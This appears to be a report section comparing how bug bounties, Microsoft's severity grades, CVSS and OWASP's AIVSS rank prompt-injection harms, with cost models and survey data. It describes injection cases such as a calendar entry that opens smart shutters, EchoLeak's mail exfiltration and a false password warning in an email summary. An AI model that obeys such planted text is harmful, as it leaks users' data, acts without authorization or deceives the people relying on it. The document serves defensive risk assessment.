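A company that receives a report of a prompt injection flaw has to decide how urgently to fix it, and perhaps how much to pay the person who found it. Some companies publish the rules they use, which may be a severity scale or the terms of a bug bounty, a program that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Both require comparing the harms an injection can cause, so they are the closest thing to an official ranking of those harms.

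### Google's price list

Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. The highest base reward is $20,000, and multipliers can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that rewards vary by harm, with up to $20,000 for "rogue actions", $15,000 for sensitive data exfiltration and up to $5,000 for phishing enablement. The highest rewards apply to flagship products, including Search, the Gemini apps, Gmail and Drive.

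Rogue actions are unauthorized changes to a victim's account or data. In one example from heise's *Google*, a manipulated calendar entry opens the victim's smart shutters and switches her lights on or off.

Google pays up to $15,000 for either harm in its second tier of "standard" products, such as its coding agent Jules, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google therefore ranks unauthorized actions above disclosure only in its flagship products, perhaps because one account there can control a person's mail, files and home devices.

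Loss of availability ranks far lower. Google accepts reports of denial of service only if the effect persists. VPNHub pays $100 for a flaw that denies other users access to a standard product, while a way to steal data from the same product could earn $15,000.

The $5,000 for phishing applies only if an attacker can inject HTML, the code that web pages are written in, into a Google-branded site. The HTML also has to persist, reach other users and appear without a warning that a user wrote it, and Google has to find the attack convincing. The false password warning in a Gemini email summary might not qualify, since the attacker only got Gemini to add a few sentences. A summary with false bank details for a supplier probably wouldn't qualify either.

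Google has a separate category for persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* calls this context manipulation and lists a reward of up to $5,000. The category could cover a false instruction planted in an assistant's memory, in which case Google pays for some lasting deception but not for a single false answer.

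### What Google means by excluding prompt injection

Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek report that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope for Google's bug bounty. But Google pays for reports of the calendar attack on the smart shutters, which is a prompt injection, so the exclusion seems to apply to injections that affect only the text the model produces. According to heise, an injection still qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the state of their account.

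Google (2023) made a similar distinction in its earlier criteria, which excluded misleading content that people generate in their own sessions but covered injections into tools whose answers inform decisions that directly affect a victim. Such tools might include a program that scores CVs.

Google wants people to report problems with content through the feedback buttons in its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this feedback records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. Fixing a content problem usually takes more training for the whole model, whereas a security team can often fix a leak by blocking one route the data could take out.

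That is a reasonable way to handle a model's ordinary mistakes, but a feedback button only helps if somebody notices that the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, fewer than one in ten people noticed when they had seen only a general disclaimer. A researcher who has deliberately built a deceptive injection knows what is wrong with the answer, but has little financial reason to tell Google.

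### Microsoft's grades

Microsoft's security staff use the company's severity classification for AI systems as a guide when they sort incoming reports. As of November 2024, the grade for a prompt injection depended on what it lets an attacker do and how much the victim has to do for the attack to work.

- The flaw is critical if the attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on her behalf, without any interaction from her.
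- It is important, a lower grade, if the attacker can do either of those things but needs the victim to click at least once.
- It gets no severity grade if the attacker can only influence the model's output. Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

Data disclosure and unauthorized actions therefore get the same grade, and cases differ only in what the victim has to do. This makes sense because an attack that needs no click can affect everyone who receives the email. But requiring a click gives little protection. If an attacker emails 1,000 employees and 5% of them click, he has access to 50 mailboxes and may need only one.

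Microsoft doesn't seem to follow the rule strictly. SearchLeak, the flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, needed one click, which should have made it "important", but Microsoft rated it "critical". Its staff are also supposed to consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, and many people would click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft may also have changed its rules since 2024.

Microsoft's classification treats deception inconsistently. It grades a flaw as critical if an attacker can tamper with a model's training data and the model generates content that other users see, but it gives no grade to a flaw that lets an attacker change what users see by planting text in a document. The higher grade makes sense because a corrupted model can mislead everyone who uses it, though a planted document or a false memory can also keep misleading people for months.

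The severity rating for disclosure depends partly on the data. Microsoft rates extracting another user's input as important if the input is confidential and low if it is general or public. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope whatever the prompt contains, so Microsoft doesn't treat it as a vulnerability. The classification has no entry for loss of availability, although Microsoft says the list may be incomplete.

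### OpenAI's 50% rule

In March, OpenAI (2026) started a bounty for safety problems alongside its existing one for conventional security flaws. The first category listed is third-party prompt injection. A report qualifies if the attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. OpenAI puts both harms in one category and announced no reward amounts, so its terms don't rank them.

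The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. The email about employee records that OpenAI described the same month worked in half of its tests, so it would have barely qualified. This threshold keeps reviewers from spending time on attacks that succeeded once by luck, but it also excludes attacks that rarely succeed but that an attacker can repeat with little effort.

OpenAI doesn't name denial of service, and it excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or repeat information that is easy to find. It considers other flaws that lead directly to user harm case by case, so a deceptive answer could qualify, but the finder would need to identify a specific fix as well as the harm. That is possible for invisible text in an email, which a developer can strip out, but much harder for a slanted review that looks like any other.

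### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

Many public vulnerability records include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a set of formulas maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9.0 or higher is critical. Unlike the two bounties, CVSS grades loss of availability the same way as the other harms.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3 under CVSS version 3.1. A scorer grades the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as high (0.56), low (0.22) or none (0). Microsoft chose high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability.

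1. The three grades combine into a single number: 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) = 0.657. Microsoft also recorded that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope. For such flaws the formula converts 0.657 into an impact of 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15, or about 4.72.
2. Four more entries describe how easy the attack is. The attacker could work over a network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without any action by the user (0.85). Multiplying these together and then by 8.22 gives 3.89.
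3. The score is 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3.

The last entry in the second step is debatable, because the employee had to ask Copilot a question before it would retrieve the email. If a scorer counted this as user interaction, the entry would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.2, which is high but no longer critical. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, fits assistants better because it has an intermediate option for users who trigger an attack without doing anything unusual.

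### How CVSS compares the harms

The formula gives the three properties equal weight. The table shows its scores for several injections, assuming the attacks are otherwise as easy as EchoLeak and the damage stays within the vulnerable component. In that case, the impact is 6.42 times the combined number from the first step, and the score is the sum of impact and ease.

| What the injection does | Grades | Score if the victim does nothing | Score if the victim has to act |
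|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all of an employee's mail | Confidentiality high | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Alters the bank details in the supplier records | Integrity high | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Takes the assistant offline | Availability high | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Makes the assistant slow | Availability low | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Deletes the contracts folder | Integrity and availability high | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Runs the attacker's code on the employee's computer | All three high | 9.8 | 8.8 |

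Stealing the mail and taking the assistant offline get the same base score, though few companies would consider the losses equal. The base score isn't intended to reflect that difference, so CVSS lets an organization record how much each property matters to it. This can change the score for the stolen mail from 7.5 to anywhere between 5.7 and 9.3.

The bottom row supports ranking unauthorized actions first, because an attacker who can run code can also cause the other losses. The score for the contracts folder depends on how the scorer classifies the deletion. It is 7.5 if they count the deletion only under integrity, and 9.1 if they also count it under availability.

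### Why deception and cost are hard to enter

CVSS has no separate metric for deception, so scorers could grade the false password warning in Gemini's email summary differently. The victim has to click to get the summary, so the right-hand column applies. The injection hasn't altered her email or her account, so a strict scorer could enter "none" for all three properties and get 0. A scorer who treats the summary as data the attacker has partly altered could enter low integrity and get 4.3, or high integrity and get 6.5. A scorer who assumes that the victim calls the number, gives away her password and loses control of her mail could enter high confidentiality and high integrity and get 8.1.

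Under the CVSS specification, scorers should count a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. This works well for software, which behaves much the same way each time, but victims vary in whether they believe a warning. The User Interaction metric records whether a victim has to do something, not how likely she is to do it. Version 4.0 also lets an organization record a danger to physical safety, but it has no equivalent for a false belief.

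Runaway cost is nearly as hard to score, because the availability grade only describes whether people can use the system. If an attacker plants a puzzle that makes a model use 13 times as many reasoning tokens but the answers still arrive on time, a scorer could reasonably enter "none" for availability, even though the company may have lost thousands of dollars.

### OWASP's additions for agents

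OWASP, which publishes the LLM Top 10, has tried to adapt CVSS to agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The system is meant to help organizations decide which risks to deal with first, including whether to limit an agent's features or stop using it. According to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, version 0.8 of March 2026 starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can call. The result is still a number from 0 to 10.

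Suppose two companies run the same assistant with the same flaw, but one requires an employee to approve each outgoing message and the other lets the assistant send messages alone. AIVSS is meant to give the second company a higher score. CVSS already allows some adjustments, which AI Era overlooks when it says AIVSS is necessary because CVSS treats a flaw as a fixed property of code. But those adjustments weren't designed for agents, and a separate question about autonomy makes a scorer consider it.

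AIVSS's additions may count some facts twice. An assistant's tools determine how much data it can leak or how many files it can delete, so a scorer has already considered the tools before rating them for AIVSS. The additions also don't help in scoring deception, which needs neither tools nor autonomy.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Data disclosure | Unauthorized action | Deception of users | Loss of availability |
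|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI bounty | Up to $15,000 | Up to $20,000 | Up to $5,000 for a narrow kind of phishing | $100 in standard products, if the effect persists |
| Microsoft's classification | Critical, or important if the victim has to click | The same | No severity grade | No entry |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | In scope if the attack works half the time | The same | Case by case at most | Not named |
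| CVSS 3.1, easy attack on a passive victim | 7.5 | 7.5, rising to 9.8 if the attacker can run code | 0 or more, depending on the scorer | 7.5 for an outage, 5.3 for a slowdown |

The schemes rate both data disclosure and unauthorized actions as serious and place them close together. Unauthorized actions rank higher only for Google's flagship products and for attacks that run code. OWASP's 2026 list has the opposite order, with disclosure second and excessive agency third. These rankings give a security team little reason to treat either harm as worse in general.

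The rankings differ most on availability. CVSS rates an outage as severely as a leak, while Google pays a tiny fraction as much for an outage, and the two other companies don't list outages for prompt injection. This may be partly because CVSS has to cover power stations and hospital equipment as well as chatbots.

These schemes mostly leave out deception. Google covers a small part of it, Microsoft sends it to a different process, and CVSS leaves it to the scorer's judgment. A company that takes its priorities from these schemes will tend to neglect deception, even if its assistant only answers questions.

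### What a price can show

A low reward is weak evidence that a harm is small. Google pays up to $1.5 million for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone's security chip without the user clicking anything and keeps control of it, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, reports a top reward of $250,000 for gaining full administrative control in Google's cloud. The top reward for the phone attack is 75 times the highest base reward for an AI flaw, but a hijacked phone is hardly 75 times as harmful to its owner as a hijacked Gmail account. Very few people can break the chip, and Google has to pay them enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

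Bounties also change much faster than harms do. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reports that Google quadrupled its base rates for memory safety flaws in Chrome after earlier reductions. The harm a stolen password does to a Chrome user didn't quadruple in that time. When Google revised its Android and Chrome bounties in May 2026, it said it was favouring the flaws that pose the highest risk to users, but also those that AI tools find hard to detect, which is not a measure of harm.

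The work of reviewing reports may also affect bounties. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that it has stopped accepting some reports about its open-source products because invalid AI-generated ones overwhelmed its reviewers. Almost anyone can make a chatbot slow or get it to say something false. If Google paid $15,000 for either, it would probably receive far more reports than it could check. The low bounty for denial of service may reflect this workload more than how much Google thinks an outage costs.

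A bounty also reflects what the company itself could lose. Google, for example, may lose a customer and face regulators if an injection leaks that customer's mail. But when a hidden line in a CV pushes a better candidate down the list, or a planted recommendation leads a shopper to buy a worse product, the candidate or shopper bears the loss and may never learn of it. Companies don't have to account for these losses when they set bounties on AI products, because the people harmed aren't in a position to demand it.

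The prices also add to the bias towards leaks in published research, since a researcher can earn $15,000 for a leak and nothing for a misleading summary. Google may soon strengthen this effect. Its *Expanding Transparency* announces that Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty programme after 1 December 2026 if they earned at least $10,000. If Google applies the same rule to AI products, reports of data theft and rogue actions could reach the threshold, but a report of phishing enablement couldn't, since it earns at most $7,500 ($5,000 with the largest multiplier).

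## What decides the ranking in a particular deployment

A bounty or severity scale has to cover many applications, so it can only rank the harms in general. A security team can be more specific because it knows what its application reads and can do, and who relies on the answers. Differences in these facts explain much of the disagreement between the rankings.

### Where the rankings disagree

David C's worst-case rule ignores likelihood and usually puts unauthorized actions first for an agent with powerful tools. An expected-loss ranking multiplies each loss by how often it is expected to happen, so a small, frequent loss can rank above a large, rare one. This requires a company to estimate how many attacks its application faces and how many succeed, perhaps from its own logs or a decoy agent.

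Evidence can settle only part of the choice between the two methods, because the choice also depends on how large a loss the organization can absorb. A company that would be bankrupted by one $5 million loss has good reason to plan for the worst case, even if it is improbable. A large bank can absorb that loss and plan around its average losses over many years. Some researchers want software to assess these risks while an agent runs. *RATION* (2026) applies quantitative risk-based access control to AI agents, which means estimating the risk of each access instead of relying only on conventional permissions.

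The rankings also differ in how much weight they give to irreversible damage, which is a large part of the case for putting disclosure first. A company can test how reversible an unauthorized action is by deleting a copy of the contracts folder and timing the recovery, or by asking its bank how long it has to recall a payment. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed security staff who already think about automation this way. One analyst thought responding late to an attack was riskier than locking an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. A manager worried that a model would wrongly isolate a critical server and disrupt the business. Staff can reverse both the lockout and the isolation, so it is more useful to measure what the company loses before they do.

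A third disagreement is about whose losses count. A company that counts only its own will give little weight to a planted recommendation that costs its customers money. It also may not know how much of its own loss insurance would cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds it unclear whether an injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under a cyber policy. An insurer might argue that an assistant reading a stranger's email is doing what the company set it up to do. The loss might instead fall under insurance for professional mistakes or crime, or under one of the new exclusions for AI.

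Leung and colleagues worked mainly from insurers' public descriptions, so a company would have to check its own policy and customer contracts to find out who pays. It can't learn from those documents whether to count losses it never has to pay, because that is partly a moral decision.

Disagreements about what the application can read and do are the easiest to settle. *LLM Prompt Injection*, a checklist for developers, lists questions about who can use a feature, whether it takes in outside text, whose data it reads, whether it can change anything and whether it can send requests elsewhere. Most of the answers indicate a particular harm, though deception requires only untrusted input. A team should then test the tools as an attacker would, because a list of permissions can miss a route like the shared cache in the Cline attack.

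### One calculation for three applications

A simple calculation shows how much these facts matter:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × cost per success.

All the inputs here are invented. Suppose attackers try to cause each harm 200 times a year and succeed 1% of the time, so each harm happens twice a year on average. The table gives the cost of one successful attack, followed by the expected yearly loss.

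| Harm | Public support chatbot | Mail assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | $1,000; $2,000 a year | $300,000; $600,000 a year | $200,000; $400,000 a year |
| Unauthorized action | $0; $0 a year | $100,000; $200,000 a year | $1,000,000; $2,000,000 a year |
| Deception of users | $20,000; $40,000 a year | $50,000; $100,000 a year | $10,000; $20,000 a year |
| Loss of availability | $10,000; $20,000 a year | $5,000; $10,000 a year | $20,000; $40,000 a year |
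| Largest expected loss | Deception of users | Data disclosure | Unauthorized action |

The chatbot has no tools and holds almost no private data, but many customers could act on a false refund policy or a fake support number. The mail assistant can read everything in an employee's mailbox. The coding agent can run commands and publish software, so one successful injection could reach all of the company's customers. Deception ranks first among the chatbot's harms and last among the coding agent's, even though attackers are equally active and successful against both.

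A team can also check how much its ranking depends on its guesses. For the chatbot, deception costs only twice as much as outages. If attackers caused three times as many outages, the yearly loss from them would be $60,000 and outages would rank first. For the coding agent, disclosure would rank first only if attackers achieved it more than five times as often as unauthorized actions, so that ranking would hold even if the estimate were fairly inaccurate.

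If the company blocks the mail assistant from loading outside addresses or writing to people outside the company, a leak can still reach the wrong employee, but each successful attack that discloses data costs $30,000 instead of $300,000. The yearly loss from disclosure falls from $600,000 to $60,000, which ranks it below unauthorized actions, which stay at $200,000, and deception, at $100,000.

The expected loss from all four harms falls from $910,000 to $370,000 a year, saving $540,000. A better model that halved the success rate for every harm would save $455,000 and leave disclosure ranked first. A good defence against the worst harm can move another harm to the top, so a team needs to repeat the calculation after each major change.

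### What the calculation leaves out

The number of attempts is the least reliable input, because few companies know how many injections their applications receive. This uncertainty affects the budget more than the ranking. If attackers made only two attempts a year at each harm instead of 200, the mail assistant's total expected loss would fall from $910,000 to $9,100, which might not justify an expensive defence, but disclosure would still rank first. The ranking changes only if attackers pursue some harms more than others, which they probably do, since stolen data is easier to sell than an outage. A team that wants to rank the harms therefore needs to know what attackers are trying to do, even if it can't count every attempt.

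An average cost can also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose 99 out of every 100 leaks from the mail assistant cost $50,000 and one costs $25 million. The average is still about $300,000. But at two leaks a year, a $25 million leak would happen only about once every 50 years on average. Until one did, the company would record a yearly loss of $100,000 from disclosure, half the figure for unauthorized actions, and would rank the harms in the wrong order.

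Insurers have a related problem when many customers depend on the same model. Leung and colleagues report that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but can't readily price an AI supplier's mistake that affects many customers at once.

The calculation also treats the four harms as separate events, although one injection can cause several, as Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome did. Adding up a separate loss for each harm could count the cost of the investigation more than once and miss further damage, for example if the attacker used a stolen login code to enter another system.

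One solution is to calculate the loss for each attack route instead of for each harm. For the mail assistant, one route might start with a stranger's email, continue with a search for unpaid invoices and end with a forged payment order. The team would add up all the damage along that route and count the investigation once. This also gives a fairer estimate of a defence's value, because keeping strangers' emails away from the assistant's tools would prevent both the leak and the forged order.

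### Legal duties that change the weights

The law can make a leak expensive even if nobody misuses the data. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the organization to tell the affected people as well. Failing to meet these duties can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

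A company therefore has to pay for an investigation, legal advice and perhaps thousands of letters, and may lose customers who would not otherwise have heard about the leak. In the invented example, suppose these costs make up $220,000 of the $300,000 for each leak from the mail assistant. Without the legal duty that creates them, disclosure would cost $160,000 a year and would no longer rank first, because unauthorized actions would cost $200,000.

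The deadline is especially hard to meet after an injection. The report to the authority has to describe, where possible, the kinds of records involved and roughly how many people they concern. If the attacker let the model choose what to collect, the planted text won't show what left the company. David C advises teams to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Without such logs, a company may have to assume that the attacker took everything the assistant could read.

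The GDPR's definition of a breach covers the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data as well as its disclosure. An assistant that deletes customer records or changes a patient's allergies could therefore trigger the same notification duties as one that leaks them, while leaking an acquisition plan that contains no personal data would not. This adds weight to any harm that affects personal data, of which disclosure is only the most obvious. A false product recommendation usually requires no notice, which gives companies another reason to overlook deception.

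Other laws give outages more weight in the ranking. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many hospitals, energy suppliers and other important services to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A severe disruption of service can count as significant even if no data leaks. A hospital whose staff depend on a model to sort urgent messages should therefore consider these reporting duties when it ranks loss of availability.

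### What security leaders say in surveys

Security leaders tend to rank data leaks first in surveys, partly because of how the questions are worded. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy Accenture, draws on a survey of 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, conducted from August to October 2025. Data leaks were the most common answer to the question "Which cybersecurity issues related to generative AI concern you the most?", at 34%, up from 22% a year earlier. The share choosing attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47% to 29%.

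The answer options didn't include an agent taking an unauthorized action, a user being deceived by a manipulated assistant, or an outage. The data leak option mentioned "exposure of personal data through genAI", which also covers employees pasting customer records into a chatbot. The closest option to prompt injection was the technical security of the AI systems themselves, which 15% of chief executives chose. The result shows that leaders worry about data, but not how they would rank the harms of an injection.

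The World Economic Forum's survey also asked which cyber risks concerned people most for their own organization. Chief information security officers (CISOs) ranked ransomware first, supply chain disruption second and software vulnerabilities third. AI vulnerabilities as a whole didn't make their top three, even though prompt injection may lead a list of risks to language-model applications. Chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second, after fraud and phishing.

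Companies that sell security products or advice have run several other surveys. The security vendor Proofpoint ran one, which eSecurity Planet reports in *AI and Human Risk Reshape CISO Priorities in 2026*. NeuralTrust, which sells protection for AI agents, ran another, and SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* describes its sample. The consultancy BCG ran a third with the research firm GLG and presents it in *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026).

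| Sponsor | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries | Whether they worry about losing customer data through public AI tools | 77% do |
| NeuralTrust | More than 160 security leaders | Which AI agent risks concern them most | Data leakage came first, at 62% |
| BCG and GLG | 70 of the 302 CISOs surveyed | Which capabilities their organization is "actively applying to secure AI systems, AI agents, or non-human identities" | Fewer than 20% have adopted prompt injection detection |

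Proofpoint's result is mainly about people entering data into public tools, which can happen without prompt injection. NeuralTrust's question is more relevant because it is about agents, but the company has an interest in the answer and the sample is small.

BCG describes the low use of prompt injection detection as a gap in protection, but the low use could also mean that some CISOs prefer to limit what an agent can do. With 70 answers, the margin of error on a result near 20% is about plus or minus nine percentage points, even if the sample was random. BCG and GLG also asked which AI-related threats organizations had experienced. The seven categories in the published results don't include prompt injection, and BCG classifies data leakage to AI tools as a negligent insider threat.

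Surveys of past incidents have similar problems. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* reports that agents improperly exposed or retained sensitive data at 50.1% of organizations, and that malicious or untrusted input manipulated agents at 49.6%. The first figure measures a harm and the second a cause, so a company whose agent leaked data after reading a malicious email could count toward both. NeuralTrust found that only one in five organizations had experienced a breach related to an AI agent. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, so the two surveys may have counted different things or reached different kinds of company.

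### How practitioners reason about their own systems

Interviews give a better idea of how security staff reach their judgments. Thurner and colleagues spoke to 25 people at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 about using language models in their own security work. Most interviewees were from Western Europe, and all had experience with language models, so they may have been more interested in the technology than their colleagues were.

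The researchers asked participants to rate five risks: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, over-reliance, and data leakage. They left out prompt injection because they wanted to discuss consequences rather than attack techniques, but participants kept bringing it up.

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. Participants feared that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and miss a real attack. This can happen without an injection, but deception also depends on over-reliance, because an attacker who gets a model to call an intrusion harmless still needs the analyst to believe it. The interviews are therefore a reason to give deception more weight in security monitoring than the surveys would suggest.

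Participants also thought a data leak would have a high impact, but almost all believed they could easily reduce the risk by running the model on their own servers. That keeps the data away from an outside AI provider, but it doesn't remove any part of the lethal trifecta.

A team ranking these risks would do better to ask who can get text into the context window than who can open the application. One engineer rated the risk of attacks high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. This is a reasonable start, but as EchoLeak showed, a private assistant can still read an email from anyone. A participant whose job was to test his organization's defences similarly said that a model on a company's own server is still a target.

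Some development teams use threat modeling, a structured way of finding what could go wrong in a design. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three threat modeling methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. Seven of the system's developers then reviewed the results, and the researchers asked them which three threats were the most valuable to have found, and why. That question is closer to a real decision than asking developers what worries them about AI.

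The methods found different threats and gave limited help with problems involving the software supply chain and human behaviour. The weak coverage of human behaviour could lead a team to overlook deception, even in a system whose main product is a report that customers read. The study covered one system and seven developers, which is too few to show how most teams decide. A larger study could describe the chatbot, the mail assistant and the coding agent to the same security staff and ask them to rank the four harms for each.
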